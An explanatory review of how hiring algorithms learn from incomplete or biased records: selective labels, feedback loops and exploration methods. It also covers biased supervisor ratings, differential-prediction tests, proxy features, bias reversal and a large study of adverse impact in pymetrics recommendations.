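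Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025) argue in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"* that the new ranking compares figures corrected for range restriction with figures that are not, so one method may rank above another only because its figure was corrected. This may be the most damaging criticism of the ranking. The critics want researchers to treat every method alike and to show how the results change under different assumptions. Sackett and colleagues responded in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation* (2025), and several of the critics returned to ability testing that September in an article by Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025), but neither side has conceded.

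Sackett and his co-authors make the stronger case about the old corrections. A correction calculated from employers who hired on a test makes little sense for employers who had never used it. But an uncorrected figure is closer to a lower bound than to a best estimate. For the older studies of ability tests, the true value probably lies somewhat above 0.31 and well below 0.51. The ranking of the methods is less certain, because omitting the correction most understates the value of whatever employers already hire on. Years of experience may be one of these criteria, so the 0.07 in the table could be too low for the same reason that insurance experience looked harmful among the insurer's agents.

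The dispute also affects claims about hiring algorithms. Campion's estimate for machine-learning tools was 0.20 as observed and 0.40 after corrections. Correcting for unreliable ratings raises 0.20 to about 0.28, so the rest of the increase presumably comes from correcting for range restriction. A vendor that quotes the higher figure should be able to explain how it got its value of u. According to Johnson and DeKoekkoek, SHL usually doesn't correct for range restriction, because most of its studies test current employees and it rarely has the figures needed.

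Some algorithms do need a large correction. If a model has learned to copy an employer's recruiters, its scores will correlate strongly with the decisions to hire current employees, and a study of those employees may greatly underestimate its validity. Sackett and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an employer replaces a test with another vendor's test of the same thing. They suggest giving the new test to current applicants during the validation study, without using the scores to hire. The employer could then calculate u from the spread of scores among applicants and employees instead of guessing it.

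## Learning about applicants the old process turned away

When an employer retrains its model on the people the model selected, a mistake can become permanent because the employer never sees how the rejected applicants would have performed. Suppose the call centre's first model gives low scores to people returning from two years out of work, because the few in the company's records happened to do badly. The company hires none of them. A year later it retrains the model on its latest hires. None of them had been out of work for two years, so the company can't use the new data to check whether the low scores were right or to correct them if they were wrong.

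### The feedback loop

*Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (Chien, Roberts and Ustun, 2023) uses "censoring" to mean that a system never accepts a certain kind of applicant, rather than that an outcome is late. The researchers simulated a lender, but the steps are the same in hiring. One group made up 15% of applicants, and the researchers deleted all its successful members from the first training data. In each of 12 rounds, the model chose among 100 new applicants and earlier ones who had reapplied, and the researchers retrained it on the results. It never approved anyone from the group, while a model that started with complete data approved 59% of the group's applicants.

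The lender would not have noticed this from its own records. Among people with known outcomes, the model that started with incomplete data scored a random successful applicant above a random unsuccessful one 80% of the time. Among all applicants, it did so only 67% of the time. For the model that started with complete data, both figures were 78%, so the worse model looked slightly better when judged only on known outcomes.

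The loop can also start from good data. In another simulation, a stricter pass mark in only the first round shut the group out of every later round. A call centre that raises its pass mark during a recession could accidentally shut out a group in the same way.

Retraining can even make a model more extreme. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which a model accepts only people with a certain trait, and all of them succeed. Because the data contain no failures, each retraining pushes the weight on that trait to the highest value the model allows.

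A mistake by one employer doesn't necessarily shut an applicant out everywhere. When Bommasani and colleagues simulated sending a sample of applicants to every position that used a pymetrics model, each applicant was recommended by at least one model. But nobody applies to every job, and employers rarely learn how the people they rejected did elsewhere.

### Reweighting the hires

An employer with data on everyone who applied can give extra weight to hires who resemble the applicants it usually rejects. Suppose 100 people with call centre experience and 100 without it apply, and the company hires 50 of the first group and ten of the second. If 25 of the experienced hires and seven of the inexperienced ones do well, the success rate among hires is 53%. To estimate the rate among all applicants, the company weights each hire by one divided by the probability of hiring someone like them. Each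 experienced hire then counts as two people and each inexperienced hire as ten, which gives an estimated 120 successes among 200 applicants, or 60%.

*Learning Fair Policies for Multi-stage Selection Problems from Observational Data* (Jia, Hanasusanto and colleagues, 2023) extends this to hiring in several stages, where the employer learns more about the remaining candidates at each stage. The method assumes that, at every stage, past decisions depended only on information in the data and every kind of applicant had some chance of getting through.

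Both assumptions fail for the sales firm that hired anyone with either drive or experience but recorded only experience. It hired the half of its inexperienced applicants who had drive, and 60% of those hires succeeded. Reweighting counts each of them as two applicants, so the estimate for inexperienced applicants is still 60%, while the true figure is 40%. No weight can make up for the applicants with neither trait, because the firm never hires them.

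Reweighting also becomes erratic when an employer rarely hires a certain kind of applicant. If it hired one in 100 of them, the estimate for all 100 depends on whether that one person had a good or bad year.

### Comparing lenient and strict screeners

Some employers assign applications to screeners at random, and some screeners pass more people than others. Suppose two screeners at the call centre each receive 1,000 applications. The strict one passes 100 people, of whom 30 do well. The lenient one passes 150, of whom 40 do well. Because assignment is random, the two sets of applicants should be about equally good. The lenient screener's extra 50 people therefore add ten who do well, a rate of 20%, compared with 30% for the people the strict screener passes.

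Unlike reweighting, this method allows for screeners having reasons that the data don't record. But it assumes that the lenient screener would have passed everyone the strict one did. If the two differ in what they look for, and not just in how strict they are, the subtraction compares the wrong people. The method also needs many applications, and it can't be used to learn about applicants whom even the most lenient screener rejects.

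### Bounding the unknown outcomes

An employer can calculate a best and a worst case for the success rate among all applicants without assuming anything about the ones it rejected. In the earlier example of two towns with 100 applicants each, the company hired 60 people from the first town and 20 from the second, and half of each group did well. The first town's success rate is between 30%, if every rejected applicant would have failed, and 70%, if every one would have succeeded. The second town's is between 10% and 90%. Because these ranges overlap, the company can't tell which town has the better applicants.

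The company can narrow the ranges by assuming, for instance, that the people it rejected were no better than those it hired. Neither rate could then exceed 50%. But that assumes the recruiters did no worse than chance, which may be what it wants to check.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) reaches a similar result for comparisons between algorithms and human decision-makers. When the decision-makers know things that are missing from the data, the paper derives only a partial answer, and only for some ways of measuring error. An exact answer requires essentially the same two assumptions as reweighting.

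An employer can still use wide bounds to decide where to gather more information. Hiring ten more people from the second town would narrow that town's range by ten percentage points. *Hidden Tails* (2026) develops this idea for the risk of very bad outcomes, and ranks the outcomes an organisation could collect by how much uncertainty each would remove relative to its cost.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

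A model can also estimate the missing outcomes. Chang and Wiens propose a medical method in which a model trained on tested patients estimates each untested patient's probability of having the disease. The researchers then refit the model to the real and estimated outcomes together, accounting for how likely each patient was to be tested, and repeat until the estimates stabilize. In simulations and on data about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, this reduced bias between groups without making the model less accurate overall.

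The method needs data on everyone, tested or not, and it assumes that the recorded features are enough to predict the disease. It also cannot help an employer assess kinds of people it never hires. If the first model underrates people returning to work, and the company has hired none of them, the estimated outcomes will repeat the error and the next model will learn from those estimates.

Estimated outcomes can also help check whether a system treats groups fairly. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) uses estimated outcomes for rejected people because measuring the gap between groups only among accepted people can train the system towards the wrong target. The check therefore depends on how accurate the estimates are.

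De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, use human judgement to fill gaps in the outcome data. Their method looks for cases on which experts would reliably agree, learns from the experts' decisions in those cases, and learns from real outcomes in the rest. They tested it on calls to a child-abuse hotline. In hiring, it could teach a model to reject lorry drivers without a licence, even though the employer has no records of how such drivers perform. But the method assumes that experts who agree are right, so if every recruiter distrusts people returning to work, the model will learn the same bias.

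### Accepting some people at random

The most direct way to learn about rejected applicants is to hire some of them. The call centre might fill ten of its 200 jobs each year by lottery among people who meet the basic requirements but fall below the model's pass mark. On average, those ten will resemble the whole group they were drawn from, including in ways nobody recorded. Their results are a fair test only if their managers don't know who was hired by lottery.

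In the simulated lending system, Chien and colleagues accepted 1% of rejected applicants at random. Approvals in the shut-out group rose from zero to 15%, and to 21% when the lottery was weighted towards people with the lowest scores. But random choice is slow to reach small groups. If a group makes up 1% of rejected applicants, and an employer accepts one in every 100 people it would otherwise reject, it will observe only about one member of the group for every 10,000 such applicants, which is far too few to correct a model.

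Chien and colleagues also tested recourse, which means telling rejected people what they could change to be accepted. Approvals in the group rose to 42%, partly because the simulation assumed that everyone followed the advice. Recourse works best when the change improves performance. Learning the insurance products will probably help an applicant sell more of them, but adding the word "insurance" to a résumé will only raise the applicant's score. Recourse doesn't help people who can't change enough to pass.

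### Choosing applicants partly to learn from them

A lottery makes no use of what the employer already knows. The employer can explore more selectively by favouring applicants who look promising and whose prospects are uncertain. Computer scientists call the trade-off between using what is known and learning more a "bandit problem", after a gambler who must choose between a slot machine that has paid well and others he has hardly tried.

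Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, applied a well-known solution, the upper-confidence-bound rule, to choosing whom to interview. It scores each applicant as

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty

Suppose Ella studied computer science and Finn studied theatre. The company has interviewed 500 people like Ella and hired 150, or 30%. It has interviewed 20 people like Finn and hired five, or 25%. The standard errors of those rates are about 2 and 10 percentage points.

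| Applicant | Predicted chance | Bonus for uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ella | 30% | 4 points | 34 |
| Finn | 25% | 19 points | 44 |

An ordinary supervised model would select Ella for an interview, but the exploring model would select Finn. Suppose the company then interviews 80 more people like him, bringing the total to 100. If it has hired 15 of them, the prediction falls to 15%, the bonus shrinks to seven points, and Ella scores higher, 34 to 22. If it has hired 35, theatre graduates score higher than Ella even without the bonus. The company might never have learned this without exploration.

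The study's algorithm measures uncertainty across all of an applicant's features at once:

uncertainty = √((x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄))

Here x lists the applicant's features, x̄ is their average in the training data, and V adds up how much the features vary and move together in those data. The bonus is large for applicants with unusual features or combinations of features. As more people like them enter the data, V grows and the bonus shrinks.

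### What the exploring model chose

Li and colleagues studied 88,666 applications to a large American company between January 2016 and April 2019, for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants on their résumés alone, and one in ten interviews led to a hire. The researchers trained a supervised model and an exploring model on people interviewed in 2016 and 2017. They then compared the applicants that each model and the recruiters selected for the same number of interviews from nearly 40,000 later applications.

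The main results concern who got an interview and the hiring yield, the share of interviewed applicants who end up hired:

| Who chose | Black or Hispanic share of those chosen | Hiring yield |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Supervised model | 4.2% | 32% (estimated) |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% (estimated) |

Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants. The exploring model had no instruction to favour them, but it gave them slightly larger bonuses on average, partly because the training data contained fewer people like them. Both models chose more women than the recruiters did.

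The 24.3% figure comes from a version that used race, ethnicity and gender as inputs, which may expose an employer to claims of unequal treatment. Without those inputs, the figure was 14%, still above the recruiters', and the hiring yield fell only slightly.

Li and colleagues first released the study in 2020, and the *Review of Economic Studies* published it in 2026. The accepted version has the same main results as a November 2024 draft.

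### How far to trust the yields

The models never chose anyone for a real interview, and the company had not interviewed many of the people they favoured. Li and colleagues therefore estimated the models' performance in three ways.

The first comparison covered only applicants the company had interviewed. Those with high scores from either model were more likely to be hired, while the recruiters' preferences had almost no relation to who was hired. The supervised model and the recruiters each picked half of the interviewees. The company had hired 17% of those picked only by the model and 7% of those picked only by the recruiters. This comparison puts the recruiters at a disadvantage, because they had already screened out the applicants they thought weakest.

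The 32% and 27% in the table come from reweighting. Hidden reasons for recruiters' decisions are less of a worry here than in most hiring, because recruiters never met the applicants and saw little more than the researchers did. For example, recruiters saw the name of an applicant's university, while the data gave only its rank. The researchers also checked that none of the applicants their models chose had an estimated chance of an interview close to zero.

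The company had assigned applications to screeners at random, so the researchers could compare lenient screeners with strict ones. Applicants picked by strict screeners were no more likely to be hired than those picked by lenient ones, which suggests that screeners were not spotting hidden strengths. Among applicants who got an interview only because they had a lenient screener, the company hired 8.5% of those in the top half of the exploring model's scores and 6.3% of those in the bottom half. For the supervised model, the figures were 8.5% and 5.6%.

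Those gaps are small, and judging by their standard errors, chance could explain both. They don't contradict the reweighted figures, because each model would have interviewed only about the top 6% of applicants, not the top half. But only the reweighting supports the claim that the models nearly tripled the hiring yield. The models probably predicted hiring better than the recruiters did, but how much better is uncertain.

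The evidence that exploration helps a company learn is even weaker. Neither model visibly improved over the 16 months, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two models' yields. One reason is that they could update a model only with people the company had interviewed. If the exploring model selected 50 theatre graduates and the company had interviewed only five, the researchers could use only those five to update it.

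To study learning directly, the researchers simulated a steady rise in the quality of Black applicants. The exploring model detected the change much sooner than the supervised one. In other simulations, a group's quality fell, and the exploring model selected fewer applicants from that group once it had data on enough of them, whereas a quota would have kept the number up.

### Being hired and doing the job well

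Both models learned from a proxy label, being hired, so a high yield means fewer wasted interviews but not necessarily better employees.

Li and colleagues had performance ratings for only 296 people from the training period, too few to build a model on. They used 180 of these people to see which scores went with a top rating, and 233 employees to see which went with promotion. Only 13% of rated workers had a top rating and 8% of hires were promoted, roughly 20 people in each case.

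Employees whom recruiters would have favoured on paper were less likely to have a top rating. Scores from the two models trained on hiring were not clearly related to ratings, although people with high exploration scores were more likely to be promoted. Scores from versions trained to predict job offers were somewhat related to top ratings but not to promotion.

These results give no sign that recruiters were passing over easy hires to find better workers. But the data only cover people who were hired, and those who looked weak on paper may have had other strengths, like the driven beginners at the sales firm. That could make the recruiters' preferences look worse than they were. There are also too few successes in the data to show that either model would have chosen better employees.

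### Who pays for exploration

In this study, exploring meant offering an interview. An unsuccessful interview takes up some of the applicant's time and a few hours of staff time. To learn about job performance, an employer has to explore by hiring people. A person who leaves a secure post for one that suits them badly may be out of work within months. Chien and colleagues warn that accepting people at random can cause this kind of harm, and that people with low scores bear the heaviest burden if the lottery favours them. Those people also gain the most from a chance they would not otherwise get.

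Employers can reduce the risk by exploring among applicants who are nearly tied, or by using paid trials and extra training. Telling people that their appointment is partly an experiment would be more honest, but it might deter some of them and affect how they perform. Rejected applicants may also object, since under a lottery two people with identical applications can get different answers, and the employer can give the loser no reason except chance.

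For the employer, the direct cost may be modest. If 60% of the call centre's usual hires do well and 45% of its exploratory hires do, giving ten jobs a year to exploration costs it one or two good employees a year. The greater difficulty is learning enough from so few people. Suppose the company knows the 60% figure accurately and wants an 80% chance of detecting that people returning to work do worse:

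| True success rate of returners | Exploratory hires needed | Time at ten a year |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | About 47 | About 5 years |
| 50% | About 190 | About 19 years |

A firm that hires 20 people a year and uses one of those hires for exploration would need 47 years to detect even the larger difference, so small firms can't do this alone. A vendor could pool results from many employers, but only if the jobs are similar and the employers judge performance in similar ways.

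This learning is slower when results take longer to arrive. Li and colleagues could retrain after every 100 applicants because interview results arrive quickly. A call centre that waits for twelve-month ratings would choose a year's recruits before learning anything from the first. During that year, the exploring model could keep picking people like Finn, because their bonus stays high until such recruits enter the training data. The developer can avoid this by counting new recruits in V as soon as they start, since the bonus depends on their features and not on their results. However, the predictions can't improve until the ratings arrive.

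Li and colleagues found no reports of employers using exploring algorithms. They expect the benefit to shrink if many firms adopt these algorithms, because the firms would then compete for the same overlooked candidates.

Exploration also depends on employers judging the new recruits fairly. *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback* (2025) models a company where people favour applicants like themselves and each new hire joins the committee that judges the next. There, good recruits from an unfamiliar group can receive poor ratings, and the hiring model would learn to stop choosing them.

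## When past ratings and hiring decisions carry bias

An employer cannot fix unfair ratings by collecting more of them. If the call centre's supervisors rate one group below another for the same work, additional ratings will have the same bias. This is label bias, a systematic gap between recorded and true outcomes that differs between groups.

Bias gets into a model's training data in three ways. A model trained on past hiring decisions copies whatever prejudices the recruiters had, and one trained on ratings copies those of the supervisors. And when managers treat a group worse at work, its members may sell less or work more slowly as a result, so even an exact record of their output understates what they can do.

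### Past hiring decisions

The best-known case is a résumé tool that Amazon began building in 2014 and later abandoned. Dastin (2018), *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, is a Reuters report based on accounts from five people familiar with the project. A team of about a dozen in Edinburgh built 500 models, each for a particular job type and location, to rate applicants from one to five stars. The models learned from ten years of résumés sent to Amazon, mostly by men, and recognised about 50,000 terms.

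By 2015 Amazon had noticed that the tool rated men and women differently for technical jobs. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It gave little weight to common programming skills and favoured verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the models to ignore the terms it had found, but couldn't rule out that they would pick up others. It had disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations.

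Dastin links the bias to the shortage of women among past applicants, but the shortage alone may not explain it. Suppose 900 men and 100 women apply, and the company hires 10% of each. The word "women's" then doesn't help a model predict who gets hired. If the company instead hires only 5% of the women, the word predicts rejection, and a model trained on hiring decisions will penalise it. A shortage alone would matter if the developers trained the models to recognise a typical past applicant or employee. Dastin does not report what Amazon trained its models to predict.

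Dastin's sources said the tool also often recommended unqualified people and gave almost random results. The case shows that a model can learn from old records to penalise women, but it is weak evidence about tools that work better.

Recruiters also have preferences that seem unrelated to race or sex. Li and colleagues cite a 2012 study of elite professional firms, where recruiters favoured applicants who shared their hobbies, such as squash. A model trained on those recruiters' decisions would score squash players higher, and so favour people whose schools had squash courts.

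### Ratings by race and sex

Supervisors have prejudices too. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* cites studies in which employees' height, looks and ethnicity influenced their ratings.

A gap between two groups' ratings does not prove bias, because the groups may have performed differently. Researchers can investigate by having supervisors of different races rate the same employees. If the size of the gap differs between supervisors who have seen the same work, at least one of them is misjudging people, but we can't tell which from the ratings alone.

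Another way is to see how people perform later. Benson, Li and Shue (2022) did this in *"Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap*, using records from 2009 to 2015 for 29,809 management-track employees of a large North American retail chain. Managers rated each employee's past performance and future potential, each on a scale from 1 to 3.

| Outcome | Women compared with men |
|---|---|
| Top rating for performance | 7.4% more likely |
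| Lowest rating for potential | 12% more likely |
| Highest rating for potential | 28% less likely |
| Promotion | 13% less likely |

The gender gap in potential ratings accounted for up to half of the gap in promotions. Women's lower potential ratings were not accurate forecasts, because women earned higher performance ratings at the next evaluation than men with the same performance and potential ratings, and were less likely to leave the company. Managers still continued to rate women's potential lower. Among employees who narrowly won promotion, women later performed better than men, which suggests that the company held women to a higher standard.

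These comparisons rely on performance ratings, which managers might have inflated for women. Benson and colleagues think this unlikely. Employees never saw their ratings, so managers could not have inflated them to raise morale, and women also did better on sales in the jobs where the company recorded them. The researchers suspect that managers gave some men high ratings for potential to keep them from leaving, since men were more likely to quit when the company passed them over.

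A hiring model trained on this chain's performance ratings would probably favour women slightly, while one trained on its potential ratings or promotions would favour men. But the potential ratings did contain useful information, and the researchers calculated that ignoring both potential ratings and sex would nearly close the promotion gap but lower the expected performance of the people promoted. Raising the potential ratings of women with top performance ratings would close the gap and improve expected performance. However, managers who knew about the adjustment might rate women's potential even lower.

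### What a small gap in ratings does

Suppose two groups of applicants to the call centre, A and B, would do equally good work, but supervisors rate everyone in Group B 0.3 standard deviations too low. That is only about a fifth of a point on a five-point form if ratings have a standard deviation of 0.7 points. Suppose also that the ratings have no other errors and that a model predicts them perfectly.

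If ratings in each group follow a bell curve and 20% of Group A pass the cut-off, the cut-off is 0.84 standard deviations above Group A's average. It is 1.14 standard deviations above Group B's average, so only about 13% of Group B pass.

| Group A passing | Group B passing | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38% | 0.76 |
| 20% | 13% | 0.63 |
| 5% | 2.6% | 0.52 |
| 2% | 0.9% | 0.46 |

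The relative disadvantage grows as the cut-off gets stricter. An employer that fills ten jobs from 500 applicants hires 2% of them, which puts it near the bottom of the table.

Yet the model looks fair on every accuracy test against the ratings. Its predictions have a correlation of 1 with the ratings in both groups, and everyone with a predicted rating of 4 is actually rated 4 in either group.

If the company followed up the people it hired, Group B's recruits would look slightly worse than Group A's, even though they perform better. At the 20% cut-off, the true performance of those who pass averages 1.64 standard deviations above the mean in Group B and 1.40 in Group A, because people in Group B have to be better to pass. But supervisors take 0.3 off Group B's ratings, so its recruits average 1.34 in the records. The company might conclude that it had been too generous to Group B.

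### When managers lower real output

An employer might hope to avoid this problem by using a measure that involves no opinion, such as how fast a cashier scans items. Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2017), in *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, studied 204 new cashiers in 34 stores of a French supermarket chain. They classed 28% of the cashiers as minority workers because their names suggested North African or sub-Saharan African origin. (French law forbids asking people their ethnicity.)

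A computer program assigned new cashiers' shifts without letting them choose, so each cashier worked under different managers on different days, more or less at random. The researchers measured managers' bias with an implicit association test, which times how quickly people sort names and words. A manager gets a higher bias score for sorting faster when North African names are paired with words like "incompetent" than when French names are.

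Biased managers might be worse managers in general, so the researchers compared each cashier's work under more and less biased managers, then compared the changes for minority cashiers with the changes for everyone else. For each standard deviation of extra bias in the manager, a minority cashier's chance of being absent rose by about one percentage point, against an average absence rate of 1.6%. Minority cashiers who came to work stayed about three minutes less. They scanned 0.28 fewer items a minute, against an average of 18.5, and took 1.2 seconds longer between customers.

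The effects on work at the till are each small, but they add up. Overall, minority cashiers served about as many customers a day as their colleagues, but under unbiased managers they served an estimated 9% more. The average minority cashier ranked at the 53rd percentile of all cashiers across all days, and at the 79th on days with unbiased managers.

Minority cashiers did not report that biased managers disliked them or gave them worse tills. But in a later survey they were less likely to remember those managers, and cashiers in general worked better under managers they remembered. Glover and colleagues conclude that biased managers probably interacted less with minority staff, who then made less effort.

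The size of the effect is uncertain. The same person's scores on two implicit association tests correlate at only about 0.56, so the true effects may be larger than the measured ones. Only 13% of managers showed little bias or a preference for minorities, so the estimate of how cashiers perform without bias draws directly on few managers. Managers also took the test an average of 17 months after the period studied, and the researchers can't fully rule out that earlier experience with minority staff had shaped their scores.

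The tills recorded the cashiers' speed accurately. A model trained on those records would correctly predict that the two groups would perform about equally under the chain's existing managers, but not that minority applicants could perform better under other managers. In a company where managers' treatment of a group pushed its output below average, the model would recommend fewer applicants from that group, and they would lose jobs because of how managers had treated other people. To solve the employer's problem, the managers would have to change how they treat their staff, because adjusting the records would still leave new recruits working for the same managers.

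### The standard test for biased prediction

Psychologists usually look for bias by asking whether the same score predicts the same performance in every group. They fit an equation such as

performance = a + b × score + c × group + d × score × group

where "group" is 0 for Group A and 1 for Group B. If c and d are both zero, one straight line fits both groups and the test finds no bias. If Group B performs worse than Group A's line predicts, the scores overpredict its performance, which psychologists read as a bias in its favour. If Group B performs better than the line predicts, the scores are holding back good applicants. The name for this test is differential prediction.

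Studies have often found that mental ability tests overpredict minority groups' job performance. The title of a 2015 article, listed in Exaly's *Christopher M Berry publications by year*, states that these tests "still overpredict African Americans' job performance". For Hispanic applicants, *Challenging conclusions about predictive bias* (2021) puts the overprediction at 0.04 to 0.20 standard deviations, depending on the statistical corrections. This differs substantially from the conclusion of a 2020 study by Berry and colleagues, partly because the two studies corrected for range restriction differently.

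Researchers also ask whether tests predict less accurately within some ethnic groups. In *Differential Validity for Cognitive Ability Tests in Employment and Educational Settings*, Roth, Le and colleagues consider whether range restriction explains most of these differences. It could, because a test that is equally accurate for two groups looks less accurate in the group that the employer selected more strictly on test scores.

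The test for biased prediction assumes that the performance measure is fair. Suppose again that Groups A and B perform equally well, and that each standard deviation on a selection test predicts 0.3 standard deviations of performance. The result then depends on errors in both the scores and the ratings:

| Group B's test scores | Group B's ratings | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | Fair | No bias |
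| 1 standard deviation too low | Fair | Biased against Group B |
| Fair | 0.3 standard deviations too low | Biased in favour of Group B |
| 1 standard deviation too low | 0.3 standard deviations too low | No bias |

The method works in the second row, which is the case it was designed for. In the third row, a fair selection test looks lenient toward Group B, and an employer that "corrected" it would start discriminating against that group. In the last row, the two errors cancel out, so an unfair test appears fair. This is likely to happen with a model trained on biased ratings, because it learns to make its scores match those ratings.

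The overprediction in real studies is therefore hard to interpret. If supervisors rate Hispanic employees fairly, the tests slightly favour Hispanic applicants. If supervisors rate them 0.3 standard deviations too low, an apparent overprediction of 0.20 is really an underprediction of 0.10.

Random error in a selection test can also produce overprediction. Suppose the groups differ by one standard deviation in actual ability, which leads to a gap of 0.30 in performance. If the test has a reliability of 0.80, its errors flatten the regression line, which then predicts a gap of only 0.24. Group B's performance will be 0.06 below the prediction, even without any unfair treatment.

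An employer can repeat the analysis with a measure that doesn't depend on supervisors' opinions, such as sales. If the overprediction appears with ratings but not with sales, biased ratings are a likely cause. If it appears with both, the supermarket study suggests checking how managers treat the group before concluding that the selection test is lenient.

### Leaving race and sex out of the data

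Employers often remove race and sex from a model's inputs. This stops the model from using them directly, but the labels stay the same, and other features can still reveal a person's race or sex.

Suppose Groups A and B are the same size, and supervisors rate Group B 0.3 standard deviations too low. On their résumés, 80% of Group B and 20% of Group A mention netball, which has nothing to do with performance. Since 80% of the people who mention netball belong to Group B, their ratings are 0.24 too low on average, compared with 0.06 for everyone else. A model trained on these ratings without group labels will therefore take 0.18 off the score of anyone who mentions netball.

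That restores a gap of about 0.11 between the groups' average scores, more than a third of the original bias, from a single feature. With hundreds of features, a model may predict almost everyone's group and restore nearly all of the bias. Removing group membership would work only if none of the remaining features were related to it. Members of Group A who play netball also lose points, although the supervisors weren't biased against them.

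A developer could look for such features and delete them too, as Amazon tried to do. But many features are related to both group membership and performance, and *Don't let Ricci v. DeStefano Hold You Back* (Salem, Desai and Gupta, 2022) points out that deleting them may throw away valuable information. The paper also cites research suggesting that an algorithm needs to know which group each person belongs to in order to correct existing bias.

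The simplest correction assumes that the bias is the same for everyone in a group, so the scores rank people correctly within each group but not across groups. If the company knew that supervisors took 0.3 off every rating in Group B, it could add 0.3 back. In practice, nobody knows the right figure. Salem and colleagues add that bias may vary within a group. A woman from a poor family may face more than a woman from a rich one. Treating applicants differently by race or sex may also break the law, even when the purpose is to undo a bias.

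### How biased hiring can favour the group it harmed

Rambachan and Roth (2019) prove in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that a manager's bias against a group can make a model more favourable to that group, contrary to the common saying about algorithms, "bias in, bias out".

Suppose 100 people from Group A and 100 from Group B apply with identical résumés. In each group, interviews reveal 20 excellent applicants with a 90% chance of doing the job well, 30 decent ones with a 60% chance, and 50 weak ones with a 30% chance. The manager hires the excellent and decent applicants from Group A but only the excellent ones from Group B. Nobody records the interview results.

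What a model learns from this depends on its label:

| Label and people in the data | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Performed well, among people hired | 72% | 90% |
| Was hired, among all applicants | 50% | 20% |
| Performed well, with rejected applicants counted as failures | 36% | 18% |

A model trained on how well hired people performed gives higher scores to Group B, which Rambachan and Roth call bias reversal. With either of the other labels, the model inherits the manager's bias.

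The general argument is short. For applicants with a given résumé, write expected performance as μ + U, where μ is their average and U is what the manager learns from the interview. The manager hires people from Group A if μ + U is at least c, and people from Group B if it is at least c + τ, where τ measures the bias. A model trained on the hires predicts, for Group B,

μ + the average of U among people with U ≥ c + τ − μ

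A more biased manager has a larger τ, which removes the lowest values of U from the average. The prediction for Group B therefore rises or stays the same, while the prediction for Group A does not change.

This argument requires the manager to learn something useful from interviews that is missing from the data. If the interviews revealed nothing, Group B's hires would be no better than its other applicants with the same résumés. The manager must also tell good applicants from bad ones in both groups, and differ only in setting a higher bar for Group B. The argument can still hold if the manager makes random mistakes, but it may fail if stereotypes make the manager a worse judge of Group B.

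The performance measure must also be fair. If supervisors mark down so many of Group B's recruits that only 65% appear to do well, instead of 90%, the model will favour Group A. Finally, the model's data must include group membership or other features that reveal it. Otherwise the effect can favour either group.

Rambachan and Roth tested their theory on records of police searches in New York, not on hiring data. They withheld from the model the officers' reasons for stopping people, and simulated police forces with different degrees of bias against Black pedestrians. As the bias grew, a model trained on what the searches found put fewer Black pedestrians in the half it rated riskiest, while models trained on the decision to search put more in that half.

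A model can favour a group and still judge it inaccurately. In the hiring example, 51% of all applicants in each group would do well, so the model's estimates of 72% and 90% are both too high. If the company replaced its interviews with the model, recruits from both groups would do worse than predicted, especially those from Group B. By the same theory, an employer that set a lower bar for a group would create records that made the group look worse.

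The French supermarkets may have had two biases that concealed each other's effects. Glover and colleagues suspect that the chain held minority applicants to a higher standard. The minority cashiers it hired would then have been stronger than their colleagues, but biased managers lowered their output, so the two groups' records looked alike.

### Four million applications through one vendor

In 2026, a Stanford-led team (Bommasani and colleagues) published the largest study of race and hiring algorithms in use. pymetrics gave them records of about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022.

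The researchers looked for adverse impact, which means a markedly lower selection rate for one group than for another, whatever the intent. As a rule of thumb, US regulators suspect adverse impact when a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most-selected group. The researchers also required that the gap be unlikely to be due to chance, after adjusting for the many positions they tested. They could include only the roughly 40% of people who had reported their race, and only positions with at least 30 applicants who had done so.

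| Group | Recommended, all positions together | Positions with adverse impact against the group |
|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 10.6% |

When all positions are combined, the rate for Black applicants is 90% of the rate for white applicants, well above four-fifths. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier done a similar calculation and found nothing that called for scrutiny. But combining positions can hide large gaps. Suppose a vendor recommends 60% of Black applicants and 40% of white applicants for warehouse jobs, but 40% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants for finance jobs. If each group's applicants are split evenly between the two kinds of job, both groups have an overall rate of 50%.

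Bommasani and colleagues therefore tested each position separately. Positions with adverse impact against Black applicants received 26% of all applications from Black people, and 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one such position. For Asian applicants, the corresponding figures were 15% and 19%. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants to those positions at the same rate as the most-selected group, about 11,500 more applications from Black people and 29,300 more from Asian people would have passed.

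Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary the researchers wrote of their study, states that such tools "increase racial bias". The study's data do not show an increase, because the researchers don't know whom the same employers would have chosen without the tool.

The cause of the gaps is also unclear. The games did not ask about race, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model. The labels may be partly responsible, since each model learned to pick out people who resembled current employees. If an employer's recruiters had favoured one group, and that group tended to play the games differently, the model would have learned to prefer that way of playing. But this is only a possibility, because the researchers could not see how pymetrics developed its models.

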